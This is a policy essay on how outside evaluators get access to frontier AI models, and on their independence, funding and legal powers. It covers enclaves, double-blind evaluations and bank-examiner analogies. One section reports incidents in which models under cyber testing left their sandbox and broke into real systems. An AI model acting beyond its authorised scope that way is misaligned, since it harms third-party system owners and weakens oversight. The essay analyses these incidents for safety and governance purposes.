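Stolen passwords, and accounts that stay open after an evaluation ends, can make any of these risks worse.

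The ratings support the developers' concern about internals, but they also show that ordinary queries carry substantial risks. A rival can train an imitation on a model's answers, and most attempts to bypass safeguards need only a prompt. Developers accept these risks from paying customers because they sell query access. They can refuse an evaluator without losing revenue, so how much access they grant doesn't depend on risk alone.

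Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real examples don't involve evaluation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its models on outputs from OpenAI's models, and American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets. The example closest to researcher access is from 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights appeared on a file-sharing network. That leak is a good reason not to hand out copies of a closed model, but it is weak evidence about the risk from evaluators who work on the developer's own servers.

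The taskforce recommends a shared vocabulary and suggests using the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. It also wants common practices for granting, monitoring and ending access, and better evidence about incidents so that others can correct the ratings. Its suggested controls include credentials that expire automatically, logged sessions, security screening for evaluators and environments that prevent file exports.

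Developers can cite the report to support such controls, but it gives them little basis for refusing access. Hurel and colleagues reject "a blanket restriction", and the first recommendation in RUSI's summary is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

### When outside tests reached real systems

The taskforce focused on people who abuse access or make mistakes with it, and largely set aside models that misbehave on their own. In the summer of 2026, human mistakes combined with model misbehavior.

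Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems while being tested without their usual cyber safeguards. A third party had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) reports a similar failure at Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models. One of the models broke into a real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's data, but its audit was still under way.

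The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately connected its tests to the internet to make them more realistic, then identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the exercise. OpenAI says two involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the institute found no real-world harm from the actions of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

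Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for what Reuters reports as "several weeks", and briefly stopped its internal ones. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It has since resumed external evaluations and asked every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

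- run tests in an isolated environment, with no internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation;
- have the model look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close human supervision;
- confirm that each task is solvable, because models facing an impossible task often look for a solution elsewhere;
- tell the model which targets and actions are allowed;
- monitor the model continuously and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

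Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. OpenAI's August 4 response was less definite and included no finished rules. OpenAI promised to review how it identifies high-risk evaluations, decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and learns of incidents. It also planned to meet with other developers, evaluators and government institutes.

These incidents give developers their strongest argument for setting conditions on outside tests. The owners of the affected systems had not agreed to the tests, and neither a developer nor an evaluator can accept a risk on their behalf. A temporary suspension was a reasonable response, especially since Anthropic also briefly stopped its own tests.

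The incidents are much weaker evidence for keeping evaluators away from model internals. The danger came from capable models that could act on the internet with their safeguards lowered. Letting the evaluators read activations would not have added to that danger, and might have helped them notice that something was wrong. Careful selection of evaluators did not prevent the incidents either, since Irregular was OpenAI's own testing partner. Developers' own tests can also lead to incidents, as when the Hugging Face incident in July began in an internal OpenAI evaluation.

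Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The outside tests exposed the problem, but they also harmed strangers.

### How an evaluator can study a model without a copy

Because theft and leaks require someone to take information away, engineers have developed several ways for evaluators to analyze a model without receiving a copy of it.

The simplest form of controlled access is a secure room, where evaluators work on the developer's machines and cannot take files out. The evaluators have to trust that those machines run the model they came to examine, and the developer can watch them work. With a remote interface, evaluators send in their analysis, the developer's servers run it, and only the results come back. But the developer can see the test questions and could train later models on them.

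Confidential computing is meant to protect both sides. A processor sets aside a protected area, called an enclave, whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read. The processor also issues an attestation, a signed record of the software running in the enclave. A study of a model's internals could then work as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator inspect the analysis code and agree on it.
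2. The enclave loads the code, and the processor signs a digital fingerprint of it.
3. Both sides check the fingerprint. The developer then releases the key to its encrypted weights, and the evaluator releases the key to its encrypted test prompts.
4. The code runs the model on the prompts, records the activations and calculates the evaluator's measurements.
5. A filter releases the results that the two sides agreed to share, and the enclave deletes everything else.

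The filter's limit on the amount of data matters a great deal. Suppose a model has a trillion weights that take up one byte each, and the filter lets ten megabytes leave per day. Copying the weights would take

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per day = 100,000 days

or about 274 years. Activations are large too. If a layer produces 8,000 numbers of two bytes each for every token, the daily limit is enough for the activations of only 625 tokens at that layer. An evaluator with thousands of prompts would have to run a probe inside the enclave and take out its scores, which need only a few bytes each.

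This works well when the evaluator knows in advance what to measure. It works less well for exploratory interpretability research, where researchers often have to look at the activations before they know what to ask. A size limit also does little to protect trade secrets, because a fact such as a model's number of layers can fit into a single byte. To protect those secrets, someone has to review what the results reveal, and that person may also be able to withhold an embarrassing finding.

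### What has been built

Parts of this system already exist. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs benchmarks in enclaves on Amazon's cloud and publishes signed results in a public registry. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the auditing nonprofit AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights, using unreleased prompts that stayed hidden from Google. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* mentions an earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK institute, which used GPT-2, an old model with public weights.

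Google's pilot shows that a company can put a commercial model through such a process. But the evaluators ran benchmarks, which need only the model's answers, so they had black-box access with better secrecy on both sides. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports that the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than computing cost. Larger models will need enclaves that span many machines. Outsiders also cannot fully reproduce one part of the system software, so they must take some of it on trust.

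The demonstration most relevant to model internals comes from Pour Demain, a policy think tank. Tinfoil (2026), which supplied the enclave technology, reports that Pour Demain ran an interpretability library from the UK institute on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. Working in an enclave with the library attached added 33% to 38% overhead, which is higher than usual for confidential computing but hardly prohibitive for an important safety evaluation. Because GLM-5.1 is an open-weight model, the demonstration did not test whether a developer would trust the system with a secret one.

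*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, would combine these pieces. Its design has an enclave, a standard interface that gives evaluators measurements without the raw weights, and a controlled channel for results. The proposal also includes a formal threat model, an analysis of the remaining risks, and three ways to divide trust between the parties. It describes the enclave technology as production-ready, but the interface, which evaluators would use to study internals, still has to be built and tested. Nobody has yet shown that the interface would let an evaluator find a hidden ability, or that it would prevent a determined evaluator from extracting secrets.

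The proposal also assumes that developers refuse deep access because they fear exposing trade secrets. If so, a pilot facility could remove the main obstacle. It would help less with a developer mostly worried about delays or staff time, and not at all with one that would prefer outsiders not to examine its models.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. For now, developers can fairly reply that nobody offers a proven system for studying the internals of a closed frontier model. But few people outside these companies can test such a system, so that reply will become less persuasive if developers don't try.

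### Studying conversations that nobody may read

Anthropic has tried a similar approach with usage data. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) described an internal tool, now called Anthropic Insights, that uses Claude to find patterns across millions of conversations without human reviewers reading them. In spring 2026 the company let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, design studies that used the tool. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations.

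Researchers write a set of questions, such as what task the user is working on. Claude answers them for each conversation, and the tool groups similar answers, drops groups that are too small, and describes the rest. Anthropic's staff check every description before the researchers receive the results, and the researchers never see the conversations. The Stanford group used this method to estimate that in over half of conversations, people were delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

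In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, Anthropic (2026) says its contracts limited its review to user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, the company's confidential information, and research accuracy. The researchers may publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. According to its appendix (2026), Anthropic redacted or removed 1.8% of groups for METR, 1.9% for Stanford and 3.33% for Oxford. The Oxford figure excludes one question whose results Anthropic withheld entirely because it suspected poor wording had made them misleading.

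To test the privacy protections, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. They couldn't, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to require larger groups in future.

The same protections make mistakes harder to find. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where there is none, and nobody can read the conversations to check. Anthropic's researchers deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside groups had to practice on a public collection of chats, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on real Claude conversations.

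The arrangement also leaves out much of what outsiders might want to study. It included no business or API customers, and it returns totals rather than individual sessions. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of tests with roughly matching real sessions would be hard to reproduce from totals. Anthropic found even this limited program slow and resource-intensive. It paid for the main runs and chose groups it already knew, which is understandable for a pilot, but the company still decided who could study its users.

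### What each risk can justify

The danger of theft justifies keeping the weights on secure machines and limiting how much data can leave, but not suppressing an evaluator's conclusions, because knowing that a model conceals its reasoning doesn't help anyone copy it. Privacy likewise justifies withholding conversations, but not findings about millions of users that identify no one.

The risk of misuse can justify some limits on publication. An evaluator who finds a reliable way around a model's safeguards should normally withhold the method until the developer has fixed the problem, but can still report that the safeguards failed. Anthropic took a similar approach in its pilot, removing descriptions of how users got around safeguards but sharing most of what they had attempted. Hurel and colleagues suggest requiring evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a set number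 of hours. That duty makes sense, but a contract that let evaluators tell only the developer would go further than the risk requires, since a government may also need to act.

Limited staff time gives a developer reason to schedule evaluations or accept fewer of them, but no reason to control what evaluators publish afterward.

Trade secrecy is the hardest reason to limit, because it can justify restricting both what evaluators see and what they say. The developer usually decides what is confidential, and the explanation for a safety problem may lie in the training method it wants to protect. If an outsider had discovered why an early Claude model answered in Russian, the explanation would have involved flaws in Anthropic's training data. Hurel and colleagues also list non-compete clauses among their controls for intellectual property. These clauses are reasonable if they stop an evaluator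 from building a rival model, but they would make comparisons between models much harder if they stopped it from working for other developers.

Some secrecy has little to do with any of these risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) notes that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. Anonymity might make assessors less obvious targets for hackers, but it also prevents outsiders from asking them whether the developer described their findings fairly.

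Anthropic's right to review the outside studies for accuracy doesn't protect against any of these risks either. The company used it to request corrections to descriptions of its tool, which it knows better than the researchers do. Under another contract, a developer might use the same right to dispute a conclusion it disliked. Here, the researchers could respond by citing their explicit freedom to publish inconvenient findings.

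## The case for evaluators controlling their own work and findings

The outside groups in Anthropic's pilot could publish inconvenient findings, but Anthropic had chosen the groups, paid for the main runs and checked the results before the groups saw them. Many evaluators and academics argue that scrutiny is independent only if outsiders control how they do the work and what they say about it, however deep the access a developer gives them.

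### How an honest report can mislead

Readers can assess an evaluator's independence indirectly by asking who selects the evaluator, who sets the scope, who pays, who chooses the methods, who controls publication and who can end the relationship. A developer that makes these decisions can shape what the public learns without anyone falsifying a finding.

Selection alone can have a large effect. Suppose five honest evaluators estimate how often a model sabotages its tasks. The true rate is 10%, but their methods differ, so some consistently come out too high and others too low, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If these differences follow a normal distribution, the lowest of the five will on average lie 1.16 standard deviations below the truth. A developer that always hires that evaluator can expect a published rate of about

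10% − 1.16 × 3% ≈ 6.5%

A real developer would know less about each evaluator's leanings, so the bias would usually be smaller. Developers may also choose the individuals on an evaluation team. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors in many cases let OpenAI approve each team member and choose which staff the team speaks to.

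When an evaluation's scope is narrow, there is a risk that readers will take an accurate answer to a narrow question as general reassurance. METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 covered only whether the model could speed up AI research. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that METR said it had not assessed whether the model's behavior follows its intended goals, but someone who read only that METR had assessed the model could easily assume the assessment covered this too.

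Control over methods includes keeping tests secret from the developer, which could otherwise train on them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, therefore keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody and compares models' results on these with those on its other tasks. It gives developers only summary statistics so they can't single out particular tasks.

Money influences evaluators most where the evidence is unclear. They constantly have to decide whether an odd transcript shows deception or a mistake, and whether a weak result deserves a warning. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to give the developer the benefit of the doubt, and may do so without noticing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC (2026): "Is my business going to dry up?" An unpaid evaluator faces a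 similar problem, because the developer can refuse access to the next model.

A developer that controls publication can remove the evidence readers need to judge a conclusion. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes an existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. How much such a clause restricts the evaluator depends on how much the company regards as confidential.

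### Researchers with no contract

People who test a model through an ordinary account make most decisions about their work and findings themselves. No developer selects them, pays them or edits their reports. But the developer can close the account, and its terms of service may forbid the research.

In 2024 more than 200 people signed an open letter, *A Safe Harbor for Independent AI Evaluation*, asking AI companies to offer good-faith researchers basic protections and fairer access. The signatories argued that the public needs independent evaluation of widely used AI systems and that company policies could prevent it. ReadWrite lists among them Percy Liang of Stanford University, the journalist Julia Angwin, the AI ethics researcher Deb Raji, and Venkatasubramanian.

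The signatories complained about the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell’AI* explains that these terms were meant to stop malicious users but often prohibited safety research as well. To test whether a model will produce forbidden material, a researcher has to try to make it do so. The companies enforced their terms to varying degrees, often without explaining how, and offered no formal way to contest a suspension. Even without a lawsuit, losing an account could be a serious penalty because researchers may need it for other work.

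The signatories said this had a "chilling effect" on research. The size of the effect is hard to measure, since studies that nobody attempts leave no record. The legal threat was at least imaginable, since ReadWrite points out that OpenAI was then claiming that the New York Times' attempts to look for copyright problems in ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes two protections for researchers who follow agreed rules. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue them. Under a technical safe harbor, it would promise not to penalize them under its terms of service, for example by suspending their accounts. In return, researchers would protect people's privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the company's business. The protections would apply even if the research exposed the company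 to criticism.

A company can promise researchers protection that sounds like the 2024 proposal but covers much less. It may protect people who report flaws in its software but not those who study how its models behave. It may rule out lawsuits but keep the right to close accounts, which would meet only half of the proposal. And if the company alone decides what counts as good faith, its protection is least certain when the findings are embarrassing. These are the points to check in what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta currently offers.

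After the letter, many speakers at an October 2024 workshop again called for legal and technical safe harbors. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) contrasts their position with that of software security researchers, who already had reporting channels, legal protections and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). According to Part 2 (2024), Raji told the workshop that AI auditors lacked protection against retaliation and that the companies they audited faced little accountability.

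The 2024 signatories also wanted companies to open direct channels for reporting flaws. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance complained that "the only channel to have an impact is these 'gotcha' moments", in which someone publicly embarrasses a company. A safe harbor would make it less risky to find a flaw, but it would not oblige anyone to respond.

It also wouldn't let researchers see more of the model. Researchers with ordinary accounts have a lot of control over their studies but very little access to the model, and they usually have to give up some control to get more access. METR lists 22 risk assessments between March 2023 and September 2026 and classes 19 of them as partnerships with companies. The other three had no company involvement, and all assessed the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, most of which have public weights.

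### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

Evaluators who work with companies have tried to agree on the minimum conditions they should accept. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organizations, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the nonprofit evaluator founded and chairs the network.

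SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, describes how it complies. It asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, discloses which versions it received, and states publicly if its access was insufficient. It refuses any payment that depends on the results, and it does not let developers control its organization or finances. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers may see a report before publication and identify confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove results for being unfavorable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

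The last rule is particularly useful because a reader who knows that a redaction matters can treat the conclusion with more caution, even without knowing what the passage contained.

According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to five for SecureBio's test of its model Astra, and that SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four. Because SecureBio followed the standard, the public learned of the shortfall, which a developer's own safety report might not have mentioned. But the standard did not get SecureBio more time, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

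AEF-1 also has critics who consider it too lenient. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, compares it with conflict-of-interest rules in science and medicine. The AEF-1 checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who is waiting for a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, considers competing interests relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before a paper's submission.

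Bak-Coleman found that METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 included an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, and that METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman also found that someone who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and that the checklist did not mention the earlier job. AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not explicitly bar a competitor from doing so, though evaluators must disclose a competitor's ownership stake.

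The criticism of the employment question is right, and the question is easy to fix. The overall case is somewhat weaker, because AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts clearly, which would seem to cover a pending job offer. In the Anthropic case, Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosure, so METR had told readers more than the specific question required. None of the examples shows that a tie changed a finding, but disclosure is meant to let readers judge that for themselves, which is harder when the checklist omits recent jobs.

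Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. No disclosure form could do much about that hope, because almost every evaluator of closed models has it.

### The 2026 open letter

After several developers said they would let evaluators work inside their companies, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with stricter terms, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, on September 18, 2026. More than 100 people had signed it by then, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and Transluce later put the number above 200.

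The signatories want frontier companies to use evaluation organizations that companies of this kind neither own nor govern. These organizations should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developers and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. The signatories also ask for:

- several evaluation organizations at each company, free to explain where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff;
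- public information about methods, findings, access and terms, with limited non-disclosure agreements and direct communication with the company's board;
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering finding;
- access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

Developers could redact reports for a limited time to protect intellectual property, privacy, customers' information, security or public safety. This gives developers much of the protection they want but rules out redactions made only to spare them embarrassment. Disputes would still arise over findings that involve trade secrets, and the letter does not name anyone to settle them.

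The letter also leaves developers free to choose among independent evaluators, though the request for several organizations partly makes up for this. If all five evaluators in the earlier example published their estimates, readers would see an average close to the true 10% and how widely the estimates differed. This works only if the developer doesn't choose evaluators who all err in the same direction.

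The ban on other business would probably exclude Accenture, which Anthropic had just chosen as its first embedded evaluator. The letter does not define "significant", but the two companies already run a joint business group, which seems a clear case. Even a scrupulous evaluation team can belong to a firm that would lose more from a damaged partnership than it could earn from the evaluation.

Some signatories stand to gain from such a rule. It would keep large consulting firms out of the market, and specialists such as Transluce, whose chief executive signed, could take their place. The argument therefore deserves close examination, but the rule makes sense on its merits, and many of the academics who signed do not run evaluation firms.

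### Who pays

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and free tokens. METR has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but METR still depends on developers for access and tokens.

METR's money comes from donors instead. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions during all of 2024, according to CNBC. This makes METR less likely to need a developer's money, though donors can have interests too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators. Staff also move among the companies, charities and evaluators.

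Bak-Coleman applies a test that METR uses for its own staff, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published every potential conflict in full. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that oil companies' investors funded the charities behind environmental inspectors. The comparison is effective, but it makes little distinction between a direct payment and a distant connection through a charity. A donor who holds AI shares has less control over a particular report than a developer who can edit it. The connections matter more if one donor provides most of an evaluator's budget or can influence what it studies.

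For-profit evaluators are growing as well. Vals AI, which builds tests based on work in particular industries, went from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million in August. Investors can make an evaluator less dependent on any one customer, but they expect it to find paying customers, and AI companies are obvious candidates.

Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If Anthropic still holds its stake, a harsh assessment of OpenAI could benefit one of Goodfire's owners, while a possible sale to OpenAI could give Goodfire a reason to be lenient. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire,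 and there is no evidence that the stake or the possible sale affected its work, but readers still need to know about both.

### Pooled funding

If the developer under evaluation doesn't pay, and donations are unreliable, the industry could pay collectively. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common fund. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. With spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, that comes to

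0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

per company. The larger contribution would be more than three times what METR received in 2024.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide which assessors qualify, then select and pay them. It would also rotate assessors who work with a single company, so they don't become too attached to it. A protected channel would let assessors report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

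Koivula and Tlaie rely partly on the history of financial auditing, in which companies normally pay the firms that check their accounts. In the early 2000s, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron, which it audited while also earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie add that empirical work shows such incentives systematically bias auditors' findings in management's favor.

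This is good reason to worry about money, but Enron supports the open letter's rule more directly than it supports a pooled fund. The letter would prohibit other business like Andersen's consulting work, while a fund that paid only for the audit would have left the consulting fees in place. The auditing evidence also shows that there is a problem, but not that a pooled fund would solve it.

AI evaluators may be more vulnerable than accountants in one respect. They have no comparable set of agreed rules for deciding what a result means, so they have more room to interpret it in a client's favor.

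With a pooled fund, developers would no longer choose their own evaluators or pay them directly, which would be a considerable improvement. But the fund would not give an evaluator more than four days with a model or stop the developer from withholding the next one. Contributions would also be voluntary, so companies that disliked the results could stop paying, although losing one company would hurt the fund less than it would hurt an evaluator with only one client. Anthropic, which is paying Accenture directly, has said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

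### Whether enough evaluators would remain

Strict independence rules could disqualify many of those best able to evaluate these models. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, which probably means "their careers have crossed" with those of people at AI companies. The field has only a few dozen organizations worldwide, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR has disclosed that it works in a research center that hosts some AI company employees, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company staff.

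NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* warns that overly strict requirements for professional credentials could artificially limit the supply of evaluators. Excluding everyone who has worked at a frontier company would also limit the supply, and would remove people who know where developers' tests tend to fail. Academics and government institutes could do some of the work, as the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel points out, but they may not know how a particular company trains and monitors its models.

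This is a persuasive argument against a blanket ban on past ties. It does not justify letting a developer set the scope or approve the text, since an evaluator needs the same expertise whether or not they control those decisions. Lenient rules also carry risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly built system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

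As a compromise, evaluators could adopt rules like those of the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology, which Bak-Coleman cites. Those rules let an expert with a relevant company tie discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. A former OpenAI employee could likewise help an evaluation team understand OpenAI's monitoring tools while colleagues without such ties decided what the evidence showed. A small organization that struggled to find such colleagues could ask another evaluator to review its conclusions.

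Developers' conditions may also reduce the number of available evaluators. One person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the measures under discussion included barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Because the field is small, that would leave fewer experts for each company.

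## The case for access required by law

The AI Evaluator Forum can publish conditions, but developers decide whether to accept them. SecureBio could tell the public that it had only four days with OpenAI's model Astra, but it could not require OpenAI to give it more time. People who want the law to require access argue that a company should not decide whether it is scrutinized, just as a restaurant does not decide whether health inspectors may enter its kitchen.

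### What a statute adds to a contract

An evaluator working under contract can examine only what the developer has agreed to show. If the findings point to something outside the contract, such as an unreleased model that staff use, the evaluator has to ask the developer for permission to look into it. A statute can require the developer to hand over records, let examiners in and answer their questions truthfully, with penalties for refusing.

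Contracts protect only the people they cover. The researchers who asked for a safe harbor in 2024 depended on each company's promise not to sue them or close their accounts. Legislators could extend that protection to everyone who follows the rules and to employees who tell an examiner what their company left out.

A developer that disagrees with a contracted evaluator's warning can usually release the model anyway. A statute can require the developer to reply in writing, fix the problem by a deadline or postpone the release, even if the developer thinks the warning is mistaken.

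Competition is another reason for legislation. If a thorough evaluation delays a release by four weeks, a company that agrees to one when its rivals do not gives them a four-week lead. It may therefore refuse, even if it would accept a delay that applied to everyone. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that selective participation could put responsible developers at a disadvantage while leaving the public exposed to the least careful ones. A national law solves this problem only among the companies it covers, which may not include a foreign developer that does no business in the country.

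### How bank examiners work

American bank supervision shows how compulsory access can work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps resident teams of examiners at the largest ones. Federal law lets an examiner investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away.

If the examiners suspect that a bank underestimates how many borrowers will default, they read the loan files, compare the bank's forecasts with its actual losses and question the staff who made the forecasts. They report any serious weakness to the bank's board and managers, who have to correct it. If the bank doesn't, the OCC can order it to change its practices, fine it or, in cases of serious misconduct, remove the officers responsible.

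The OCC sets the fees that banks pay for their supervision, so a bank cannot punish a critical examiner by withholding payment. A senior examiner generally has to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined, whereas the AEF-1 checklist covers only simultaneous employment for evaluators. Banks can still escape a regulator by changing the type of license they operate under, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did when it left the OCC's supervision in 2007.

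An evaluator embedded at an AI company may work alongside staff, as a resident bank examiner does, but a contract does not give the evaluator the examiner's power to compel answers or corrections.

Even the legal power to inspect a company and order changes doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as comparable banks, according to a review by the Federal Reserve, which supervised it. The Federal Reserve's examiners had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but did not make it fix them quickly enough.

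Bank examiners also have advantages that AI examiners lack. They can eventually compare forecast losses with actual losses, and they have agreed measures of how much capital a bank needs. Nobody has a comparable measure of how likely a model is to deceive its developer.

Bank examination reports and ratings are confidential, and a bank may not publish its own, although the OCC publishes its formal orders. One reason for the secrecy is that news of a weakness could cause depositors to withdraw their money and bring down a bank that might have recovered. AI developers have no depositors, so legislators could give AI examiners a bank examiner's powers without copying the secrecy.

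### European law

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator, the European Commission, some power to inspect AI models. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough to determine whether the company complies with the Act, or if it is investigating a systemic risk (a large-scale risk from the most capable models). It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

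Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026.

The Act does not list activations or gradients among what the Commission can demand. The phrase "other technical means" seems broad enough to include them, but a developer could dispute this. The power belongs to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so academics get no general right to examine a model. The Act also doesn't require a developer to reply to findings that academics make with an ordinary account.

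Most of the detail on outside evaluators is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Meta declined. The Code asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, as well as testing the models themselves. It makes exceptions for a model that is similarly safe to one already assessed, and for a company that searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

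Appendix 3.4 covers the resources that evaluation teams need. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Appropriate access may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, and Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their own access levels. A developer and an evaluator could therefore both cite the Code while disagreeing about whether access to activations is necessary.

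The Code is more specific about models already on the market. Signatories promise some independent evaluators free access to each model's most capable released version, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safety measures. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing findings in line with stated rules. A company normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding.

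This promise comes close to the safe harbor that researchers wanted, and it covers account closures as well as lawsuits. But it protects only the evaluators that a company has admitted under its own published criteria.

### American laws and the FRONTIER bill

American states have so far relied mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports and gives outside researchers no right to examine models. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315.

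Two California bills from 2025 were meant to build up the auditing profession. SB 813, as introduced, let the state's attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models. Certification was voluntary, and developers that sought it would get some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and gave people a way to report auditors' misconduct, but it did not by itself require developers to hire an auditor.

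The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A new under secretary of commerce would license independent verification organizations to review developers' practices and responses to risks.

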